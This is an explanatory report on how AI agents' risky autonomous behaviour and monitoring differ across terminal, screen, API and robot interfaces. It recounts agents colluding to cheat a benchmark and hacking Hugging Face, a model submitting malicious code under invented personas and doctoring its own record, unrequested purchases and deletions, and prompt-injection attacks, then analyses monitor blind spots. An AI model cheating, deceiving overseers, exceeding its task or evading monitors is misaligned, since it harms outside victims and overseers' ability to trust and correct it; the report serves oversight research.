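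The lag can also be measured directly, as the time since software agents had the horizons that screen agents have now. If we count back from GPT-5 at four months per doubling, software horizons passed 20 minutes around September 2024, 21 months before Opus 4.8's result, and 65 minutes in about April 2025, 17 months before Fable 5.1's. The original estimate was 23 months, so the lag may have shrunk a little, although Fable 5.1's score comes from the modified tasks and grading. If one of these horizons were off by a factor of two, the lag would change by only four months.

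Agents have improved at using screens roughly as fast as they have at software. The lag has mostly moved from short tasks to longer ones, which newer benchmarks measure. In 2024, agents struggled to rename a file or change a setting with a mouse. Now they can do most tasks of that size but fail at longer ones, such as reimbursement claims.

Part of the remaining gap probably arises because METR's software tasks are tidier than the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can check, and it has found that agents do worse on messier ones. OSWorld 2.0 deliberately hides information and changes the situation partway through. Programmers often face missing information and changing situations too, so a software horizon measured on equally messy work would be shorter than 16 hours.

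The strongest models now lag on long office work, and they would probably struggle with much of it through any interface. Agents on OSWorld 2.0 are already allowed to write code, and Lu and colleagues' terminal harness barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's strict score there, so the screen doesn't seem to be the main cause of the remaining gap.

A stable lag protects a company less than it might seem to, because agents' time horizon on screen tasks keeps growing even while it stays behind their horizon on software tasks. A person needs only a few minutes to approve a false invoice or email a customer list to an outsider, and the best screen agents can now complete most tasks of that length.

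## Where risky autonomous behaviour has appeared first

Two of the best-documented serious incidents of 2026 happened in text-native work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a British government test. This is consistent with risky autonomy appearing first in the interfaces where agents are most capable, but the agents in both cases were taking hacking tests, so the task may explain the behaviour as much as the interface does.

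### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 8, OpenAI began running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated in its own sandbox. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other.

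Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the specified flaw. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered that other agents were running in parallel, and set up a message board that about 1,200 of them eventually used. Within hours they could work out the correct flag for any task, but they didn't submit it because they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the cheat would have worked. Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

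Nobody told the agents to cooperate or to attack a company. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of the work assignments on the board while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the group information. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined the attack. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They took part because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

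The agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems until the company cut them off on July 13. They also used a hacked sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. The report is better evidence about the agents' behaviour than about the damage, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security compromise. METR also had to rely on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contained false records of what an agent had run. The ones METR noticed were small, obvious tests, but it could have missed subtler falsifications.

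Most of the activity came from one unusual model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, and METR's report calls it "highly persistent". Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in a blog post that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

### The UK test

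The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been running a challenge in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

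AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. An agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of the runs, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

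In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but warned that in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

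AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its task. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. It researched people, wrote to them and lied about who it was, using skills that have little to do with terminals.

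Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack by restarting the agent just before it submitted the code, using simulated tools. The researchers edited the agent's summary of its work so far to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even after 16 edits, it went ahead with the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

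Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the length and difficulty of the work may contribute more to risky behaviour than the use of a terminal does, and agents that work through a graphical interface could develop the same problem as they take on longer jobs.

The same study then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

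| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

So the July incident wasn't a one-off, but the percentages are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it thought they were real. The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are just better at recognising the test. They also tested only cybersecurity challenges, so they can't say whether an agent doing accounts through a screen would behave any better.

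### The simulated network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a result about ability rather than misconduct. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, has stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models compromised it in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

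GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. That figure applies only to this network under the test conditions. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the agent a head start.

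AISI asked the agents to attack a network built for the purpose, so this wasn't risky autonomy. It does show that an agent attacking without permission could get much further than one from the spring. To find out whether text-native work is ahead in this respect, testers would need an equally demanding screen task, such as committing a long fraud through a simulated company's accounting software.

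### Mistaken purchases, deletions and misleading web pages

Minor incidents appeared in terminals and on screens within months of each other. In autumn 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked an agent to find his desktop computer on the network and connect to it. The agent did so, then began upgrading the computer's software unprompted and left the machine unable to start. In February 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, then OpenAI's screen agent, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen without asking, for about $31 with delivery. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. Lemkin later recovered the data.

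In all three cases, an agent went beyond its instructions without an attacker's help. The terminal case came first by a few months, but three anecdotes are too few to show which interface tends to see this behaviour first. The coding agents did more damage than the screen agent, mainly because they had access to something more valuable than the screen agent's grocery account.

Browser agents have a more distinctive weakness because they read pages written by strangers. In an attack called prompt injection, a page contains instructions written for the agent, and the agent may follow them as though they came from its user. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed in a demonstration with no real victim that a comment on a public forum could get Perplexity's Comet browser to reveal a user's email address and a login code.

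Anthropic measured the problem that month, while preparing to release an agent for the Chrome browser. Across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's new defences and 11.2% with them. In one case, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted them without asking. By November 2025, Anthropic was reporting a success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser tests. These figures come from deliberate attacks on 2025 models, so they don't measure how often today's screen agents cause harm in ordinary use.

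An attacker starts these cases, but they still count as risky autonomy because nobody directs each step that follows. Terminal agents are vulnerable too. During the UK test, Mythos 5 itself tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's coding assistants.

### Robots and vehicles

Self-driving cars caused serious harm years before language-model agents did, so physical control would have come first if risky autonomy included every harmful act by a machine acting alone. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was not watching the road. In 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco struck a woman whom another car had just hit, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

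But specialised driving software, not a language model, controlled those cars, and the harm came from a few seconds of bad perception or judgment, whereas the July agents worked towards a goal for days. A robot doesn't have to be good at long tasks to hurt someone, so accidents can appear early in physical control even if elaborate misconduct appears late.

Evidence on language models in robots comes mostly from experiments. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania got three robots controlled by language models to accept harmful instructions, such as taking a bomb to a place where it would hurt people. This was misuse by a person rather than an agent exceeding its orders. The robot in *HomeLoop* that switched off the stove while someone was cooking is closer to risky autonomy, though the home was simulated. Agents that program machines from a terminal make incidents harder to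 count by interface, because they work through text even when the harm is physical.

### Equal rates, unequal counts

The number of incidents that become public depends on how many agents are running and how carefully people check them, as well as on how dangerous each run is:

expected reports = N × r × d

Here N is the number of runs, r is the chance that a run leads to an incident, and d is the chance that somebody notices and reports it. In the invented example below, the first two columns have the same incident rate. In the last column, screen agents are ten times as dangerous per run.

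| | Terminal | Screen, same rate | Screen, ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Incidents per 100,000 runs | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Expected incidents | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Share noticed and reported | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Expected reports | 18 | 0.3 | 3 |

If the rates were equal, we would expect 18 terminal reports and probably no screen reports (the chance of none is about 74%). Even if screen agents were ten times as dangerous, we would still expect six times as many terminal reports as screen reports. We therefore can't tell from a list of known incidents which interface is riskier.

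It isn't obvious how to count incidents, since the Hugging Face break-in could be one or 700. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, about 2.3% of them attacked, but they hardly made 700 independent decisions. Without the message board, the number of attackers might have been close to zero.

### Why software might lead

Software could have the most incidents simply because more agents work there. In Anthropic's early-2026 study of agent autonomy, software engineering accounted for about half of the tool calls that agents made through the company's public API. Back-office automation came next, at about 9%. If incidents were equally likely per call in every field, software would produce about half of them, five or six times as many as back-office work. These shares cover only one company's customers, and they are grouped by field of work rather than by interface. An agent that handles invoices,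 for example, may never use a graphical interface.

The July incidents also happened during tests rather than in customer traffic, so their rate is better calculated from test transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides the figures. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth case in a set that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from non-cyber evaluations and training environments. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. At the original rate, those 9.2 million transcripts would contain nearly 200 such cases, but the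 search found the same four and no others as severe.

All four incidents came from cyber evaluations built by one partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when it was actually online. Much of the other work Anthropic searched was presumably text-native too, so working through text isn't enough to produce incidents like these. An agent assigned to break into computers can cause a serious incident by choosing the wrong target, while an agent fixing a bug would have to start hacking unprompted.

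Figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest the same thing. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, reports that OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks and recorded 34 flags for fairly serious misbehaviour by Astra, or about one for every 1,600 tasks. The count for GPT-5.6 Sol was 73. In Järviniemi and colleagues' hacking scenarios, Astra attempted an attack in 32% of runs, about 500 times the rate of flags in OpenAI's simulation. This ratio is rough because the two studies measured different kinds of misbehaviour. But both involved text-native work, and the difference between them is far larger than any plausible effect of switching from a terminal to a graphical interface.

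Capability probably matters too, but mostly because it affects whether an agent succeeds. In a separate analysis of its cyber evaluations, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as models became more capable, and concluded that this behaviour depends a good deal on the details of training. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped in the 100 scenarios, however, they usually cited a practical obstacle rather than the harm they would do. More capable models with the same inclinations would get past more of those obstacles.

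Some of the obstacles were in graphical interfaces. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up partly because a CAPTCHA kept it from creating an account. Better skill with these interfaces could therefore make an agent more dangerous even when it works mostly in a terminal, and an incident that depended on that skill might still be recorded as a software incident.

Wide permissions can explain only some of these cases. AISI had allowed internet access, and a misconfiguration had left it on in the four cases that Anthropic found. But OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated. They set up their message board using only the permissions needed to install software packages, and they found their own way onto the internet. Text agents also don't clearly have wider permissions than browser agents, which have internet access from the start and often have access to their user's email and shopping accounts. If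 access matters most, serious incidents with browser agents should become common as people trust them with more.

Finally, evaluators have searched software work unusually hard. After July, AISI scanned about 40,000 of its past evaluation transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic found its fourth case, a break-in from January 2026, only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. If a developer can miss a break-in in its own records for that long, many mistaken purchases and deletions in people's private accounts have probably gone unreported.

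### Data that would separate the explanations

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. A log of incidents isn't enough to calculate how often they occur. Companies would also have to publish how many runs they had in each interface, what those agents were permitted to do, and what share of the runs anyone reviewed. Incident-reporting laws don't fill this gap because they require reports of critical incidents, not uneventful runs.

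Researchers could use those figures to start separating the explanations. If software leads because more agents are deployed there, the rates per run should be similar across interfaces. If it leads because evaluators pay more attention to it, the lead should shrink when they review equal random samples from each interface. If it leads because agents there have broader permissions, a terminal agent and a screen agent with the same access should cause trouble about equally often. If capability explains the lead, the interfaces should differ mainly in how many attempts succeed.

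An experiment could hold more factors fixed. Researchers could give one model the same impossible office task through a terminal and through a graphical interface, with the same accounts, instructions and forbidden shortcut available in both. They would separately record how often the agent tried the shortcut and how often it worked. The experiment would have to run in a simulated company.

Such an experiment would have to be very large if it used ordinary tasks. If agents seriously misbehaved in six of every 10,000 terminal runs, about the rate at which OpenAI's simulation flagged Astra, and twice as often when using screens, researchers would need about 40,000 runs in each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With scenarios that tempt agents more strongly, and rates of 8% and 16%, about 250 runs in each would be enough, but the result would apply less directly to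 everyday use.

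## What a monitor can see in each interface and how to divide its effort

Even if a company knew how often its agents misbehaved in each interface, it would also have to consider what its monitors can see. A harmful run does less damage if a monitor recognises it from the record in time to step in, which is much easier in some interfaces than others. For example, an agent that books a meeting through an API leaves one line with the title, start and end, while an agent that does so on a screen leaves perhaps a dozen screenshots and a list of click positions.

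### What each interface leaves behind

| Interface | What the record contains | How much it means | How much there is to read | How soon harm can follow | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | Operation, arguments, result | A lot | Little | At once, with a single call | Easily for a calendar entry, less so for a payment |
| Terminal | Commands, output, file changes | A lot for simple commands, little for a call to a script | Little, unless the monitor also traces scripts | Seconds, with many changes at once | Backups restore files but can't recall leaked data |
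| Screen | Screenshots, clicks, typed text | Little without the picture or an explanation | A lot | One click at a time | Often, until the agent clicks "Send" |
| Robot | Video, joint positions, forces, motor commands | Very little in the numbers, more in the video | An enormous amount | Often within a second | Often not |

API calls are the easiest to judge, because the developers who offered the operation have already named it. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), a study of how to audit agents' actions before they take effect, uses a record of who acted, which tool they called, the complete arguments, and the result or error. A monitor can read a payment's amount and recipient directly from this record. To reduce the work, the study audits only messages and calls with outside effects, not read-only operations. If an agent looks up 40 suppliers and pays one invoice, the audit focuses on the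 payment. The lookups still matter as context, because the agent could pay the right amount to the wrong supplier.

Monitors make mistakes even with clear records. *StepGuard* (2026) reviews all 575 errors that its monitor, which checks tool calls one step at a time, made on a group of test sets. Of the 307 false alarms, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools. The 268 misses were more varied. The monitor overlooked a limit on authorisation or privacy in 17.5% of them, and the risk built up over several steps in another 17.5%.

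Terminal commands are also easy to search. A reviewer can look for one file name in a million commands within seconds, while a million screenshots would first need a model to read them. But one command can set off a great many actions. Suppose the log contains only this:

```
$ python3 tidy_reports.py
Done.
```

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent runs a script, the agent's own log records the command but not the files the script touches, the servers it contacts or the other programs it starts. The script might have renamed one file, or it might have deleted 300 and sent copies of the rest to a server. If the agent wrote the script during the same run, the log also contains the code, but the monitor still has to work out what the code will do with whatever it finds on the disk.

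AgentSpy records the agent from outside, through the operating system, so it captures every file, program and network address that the agent's scripts use. Bühler and colleagues tried it on 77 tasks, three times with each of three models. Among tasks where all three runs passed the usual tests, they found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of cases, and in 7% the agent had read the grading files, neither of which could be seen in the test results. A set of fixed rules caught four of the five kinds of attack they tried, with no false alarms in 50 runs, although with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 6%.

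Operating-system records are thorough but hard to interpret. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *AgentSight* that, at that level, an agent writing an analysis script looks just like one writing malware. Their system matches each event with the model output that led to it, and a second model reads the combined record. In one simulated attack, it reduced 521 events to 37. In three ordinary programming jobs, it slowed the agent by about 3% on average.

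A script can finish before anyone has started reading it, and some of its effects are permanent. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent already had the data it needed, but it uploaded the data to a public text-sharing site to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. Taking the page down doesn't help if somebody has already copied the data.

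An action on a screen reveals little on its own. A click at (512, 742) could open a browser or delete an account, so the monitor has to know what was at that position. *CORA* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, logs screenshots, text outlines of the interface, app names, action details and times. It also warns that simple taps and swipes can have irreversible results.

In Reflex's comparison, the screen agent used 46 times as many tokens as the API agent for the same job, and a monitor that read everything the screen agent read would process a similar number. Screen agents are also slower, which helps because a monitor usually has a few seconds between clicks to flag a problem.

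Robots produce the most data, but it is the hardest to read. A two-armed robot that follows 50 rows of 14 numbers every second generates about 2.5 million numbers an hour, and a reviewer can't tell from them whether the gripper is holding a cup or a knife. Much more of the record is readable when a general-purpose model controls the robot by writing code, as Claude did with Apple's robot arm. A monitor could read each program before the arm moved, and it would have time to do so because that arm spent about three quarters of each task waiting for the model.

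### Reading the agent's reasoning

Actions are easier to interpret alongside the reasoning that led to them. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues measured how much this helps, mainly with OpenAI's 2025 models. They define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is cheating. It depends on both the agent and the monitor. For example, an agent that reasons clearly in French isn't monitorable by a monitor that doesn't understand French.

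OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations, with 24 environments, in which the researchers already knew the right answer. They used three methods. In intervention tests, they changed the agent's input, for example by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, and asked the monitor whether the change had influenced the answer. In process tests, they used maths and physics problems that people can solve only with certain known theorems, and checked whether the monitor could find a valid route in the reasoning. In outcome tests, they used situations where the result reveals the behaviour. For instance, an agent that passes the tests on an impossible coding task must have cheated.

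They scored the monitors with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of runs with the behaviour that the monitor flags. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of runs without the behaviour that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flips a coin has a g-mean² of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Accuracy would be misleading. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time, but its g-mean² is zero. Other researchers have since used g-mean² on other companies' models, for example in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026).

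Intervention tests are harder to score, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it picks D 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with a hint that D is correct. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the D answers, so a monitor that flags 71% of them gets a perfect sensitivity score. But in the example from *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), the model follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses D in another 5%, so the hint accounts for 94% of the D answers. A monitor with a perfect score could therefore miss a quarter of the answers the hint caused. The paper explains that no scoring rule can fully fix this, because researchers generally can't identify those answers without knowing what the model would have done in the same run without the hint.

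Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than those that saw only tool calls and final answers. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Agents that reasoned at greater length were also easier to monitor. OpenAI therefore suggests that a company could run a smaller model with more reasoning instead of a larger model with less. The company would pay for the extra computing and might lose a little capability, a trade-off OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped, mostly because of what it wrote in its reasoning before answering.

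The monitors caught most of the misconduct in the outcome tests, except in tasks where the agent's tools failed and it had to admit that it couldn't do the job. Some agents lied in these tasks without any sign of it in their reasoning, probably because such a simple lie takes no planning. Guan and colleagues also rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The evaluations detected the resulting sharp drop in monitorability, so a company could use them to check new models.

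These results support OpenAI's decision to let its deployed monitor read agents' reasoning, but they are less useful for comparing interfaces. All of the monitors were OpenAI models, and no agent in the evaluations operated a desktop with a mouse or moved a robot. A robot model that turns images directly into movements may not write any reasoning.

### Monitoring screen agents

Anthropic released its first screen agent in October 2024 and soon found that it couldn't judge some actions one at a time. One click on an advertisement might be part of a software test, but thousands might be a scheme to defraud advertisers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the company's solution. A model first condenses each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens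 about what the user wanted and what happened. It then summarises hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, in a report that rates the potential harm and cites typical interactions. If the report looks worrying, a person reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

Anthropic's staff rated 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to judge harm from, and 98% complete enough. At that accuracy rate, a report covering 300 interactions would include about 12 inaccurate summaries. The system also flagged some harmful requests that its instructions didn't list, which a classifier trained on known harms might have missed. But because it reviews interactions after they happen, it can help Anthropic ban a user but can't stop an agent from clicking something harmful.

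*Control OSWorld* (Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov, 2026) measured how often a monitor catches individual harmful runs, and how many fewer it catches when it has to decide early. Agents worked on 318 desktop tasks, and in some runs they also carried out a harmful task the user hadn't asked for. The table gives the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's successful harmful runs that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught while raising false alarms on 3% of honest runs.

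| What the monitor saw | Judging the whole run afterwards | Judging each action beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, screenshots and the agent's comments | 97% | 71% |
| Actions and the agent's comments | 94% | 65% |
| Actions and screenshots | 75% | 33% |

Even when the agent worked on a screen, text helped the monitor most. Removing the agent's comments, the short explanations it writes for the user as it works, hurt the monitor far more than removing the screenshots, which made up most of the monitor's cost. GPT-5.2 wrote no comments, and Haiku caught only 25% of its harmful runs after the fact, while a small GPT model caught 78%. A company therefore can't assume that a monitor tested on one agent will work on another. Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov expect monitoring to be harder in real office work, where tasks are longer and vaguer.

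When harmful runs are rare, a 3% false-alarm rate also makes most alarms false. If five runs in 10,000 are harmful, even the monitor that catches 97% of them raises about 300 false alarms, roughly 60 for every real one. A company could reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but with false alarms on 1% of honest runs, the monitor that judged each action beforehand caught 49% of harmful runs.

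Accidental harm on a screen can be harder to spot because every step looks like part of the job. In *OSGuard* (2026), Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan kept the instructions of ordinary desktop tasks but changed what was on the computer. In one task, the agent had to clear the user's YouTube history, but the browser also contained other history that it was supposed to keep. The best monitor, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, correctly classified all 49 actions from the unmodified tasks but only half of the 58 from the modified ones.

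That monitor then supervised an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 45 modified tasks. Unsafe completions fell from 17 tasks (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%). The monitor turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also blocked a run that would have succeeded safely. Newer models may do better, but high accuracy on isolated actions doesn't guarantee much protection over a whole task.

### Monitoring robots

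A monitor that watches a robot has to recognise danger in video, and models have been worse at this than at recognising danger in text. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) tested leading models on scenarios based on hospital injury reports. Three of the models identified the type of risk in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. With video, accuracy fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, by 40% for GPT-5, and by a smaller amount for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini could identify the last moment for preventing an injury to within 0.75 seconds on average.

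*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 438 simulated or AI-generated videos of household robots doing something dangerous. Each video was marked with the best period for a warning, from the first visible sign of danger until 200 milliseconds before the accident became unavoidable. GPT-5.1 warned in that period in 14% of the videos, warned too early in 38% and missed the danger entirely in 29%. Claude Opus 4.1 warned too early in 67%. The best model for timing, the open model InternVL3.5-8B, warned in the best period in only 22%. A monitor that often warns too early would keep stopping robots that were doing nothing wrong, and its owner might well switch it off.

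Delay makes the problem worse, because these hazards typically develop within about a second. Pu and colleagues built a system that uses a fast model to screen the video and a slower one to examine doubtful cases. It took 3.1 seconds to respond, compared with 6.25 seconds for a single larger model. After the first sign of risk, examining ten frames a second instead of one raised the share of well-timed warnings only from 13.7% to 16.2%.

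A monitor can respond much faster if it reads the robot model's internal activity. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, used successful demonstrations to fit a simple linear formula that estimates how much of a task remains from the activity inside the model π0.5. The monitor compares this estimate, r, with the amount that should remain after t seconds if a successful run takes μ seconds on average:

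lag = r − (1 − t/μ)

If a successful run takes 40 seconds, half of the task should remain after 20 seconds. If the estimate at that point is that 0.8 of the task remains, the lag is 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm once the lag passes a set threshold. Each check takes 0.026 milliseconds, compared with about 550 milliseconds for Robometer, a video model with four billion parameters. A robot that follows 50 rows of movements a second would carry out 27 rows in the time Robometer takes.

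Bhardwaj and colleagues compared how early monitors detected failures in simulation, with false alarms on 5% of successful runs.

| Monitor | Caught by a quarter of the run | By half | By three quarters | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE-LSTM, also trained on failures | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, also trained on failures | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

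When the progress probe detected a failure, it did so on average 60% of the way through the run. On a real robot arm, it distinguished failing moments from normal ones fairly well overall, but did worse than chance at noticing spilled coffee beans, which take up only a small part of the image. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tries to anticipate failures by having a model forecast the result of a proposed movement before the robot makes it.

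These robot monitors look for failed tasks rather than misconduct. A robot smoothly carrying out a harmful instruction would appear to be on schedule, so a company would need a different monitor to judge whether the robot should be doing the job.

### Dividing a budget

A company with agents in several interfaces can compare the harm that its monitors prevent with what they cost:

value = harmful runs × harm per harmful run × share caught in time

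In this invented example, harm and cost are in arbitrary units.

| | Terminal | Screen | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful runs | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Harm per harmful run | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Share caught in time | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Harm averted | 80 | 12.5 | 4 |
| Review cost per run | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Cost of reviewing every run | 100,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Harm averted per 1,000 units of cost | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

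Terminal runs get first priority for review, even though each one is less likely to be harmful than a run in any other interface. They take little effort to review, and the monitor catches most of the harm in time to stop it.

The order depends on the assumed harm per harmful run. If a harmful screen run does h units of harm, the monitor averts 5 × h × 0.5 = 2.5h for 30,000 units of cost, or h/12 per 1,000. The screen ranks above the terminal once h exceeds 9.6, a little less than twice the assumed figure. For the robot to rank above the terminal, harm per harmful run would have to exceed 40.

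Reducing the cost of review could also change the order. If the company stopped showing screenshots to the screen monitor and this cut the cost from 3 to 1.5 per run, the screen's value would rise to 0.83 per 1,000 units, provided the monitor still caught half of the harm. The value would be 0.76 if the catch rate fell in the same proportion as in Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov's tests of judging each action beforehand. Either value would put the screen about level with the terminal.

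The company also shouldn't review every terminal run before it reviews any screen runs. Suppose a cheap filter sorts terminal runs by risk, and nine of the ten harmful runs are in the riskier half. Reviewing that half averts 72 units of harm, or 1.44 per 1,000 units of cost. Reviewing the other half averts only eight, or 0.16 per 1,000, which is a lower return than reviewing screen or robot runs. Reviewing the riskier half and all the screen and robot runs would cost 90,000 units and avert 88.5 units of harm, while reviewing all the terminal runs and nothing else would cost 100,000 and avert 80.

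The robot's rank is especially uncertain because it depends on a single harmful run. A company that finds one harmful run in 1,000 can't rule out a true rate of five in 1,000, which would put the robot first, at 2.0.

### Permissions, triggers and random checks

Some harm is easier to prevent with a permission check than to spot by monitoring. In the example, the three interfaces together cause 145 units of harm, and reviewing every run would avert 96.5 of them at a cost of 140,000. If 40% of the harm in each interface depends on making a payment or sending data outside the company, and a check on those two permissions stops nine cases in ten, the check would prevent about 52 units before a monitor had read anything. But a permission check wouldn't have saved the browsing history in Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's example, because the agent was allowed to delete history and chose the wrong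 entries. Monitors should therefore concentrate on harm that an agent can do with the permissions it is meant to have.

The company also has to decide when to redo the calculation, since harm per run will probably rise as agents learn to finish longer tasks. With the other figures unchanged, monitoring the screen becomes the better use of money once its harm per run exceeds 96% of the terminal's. If the screen's harm per run rose in proportion to the time horizon on screen tasks, which has been doubling about every four months, it would pass the current threshold of 9.6 in just under four months. But the terminal's harm per run would probably rise too, and if both doubled together, the order would stay the same. The company therefore has to compare harm in both interfaces and can't rely on a rising score on a screen benchmark alone.

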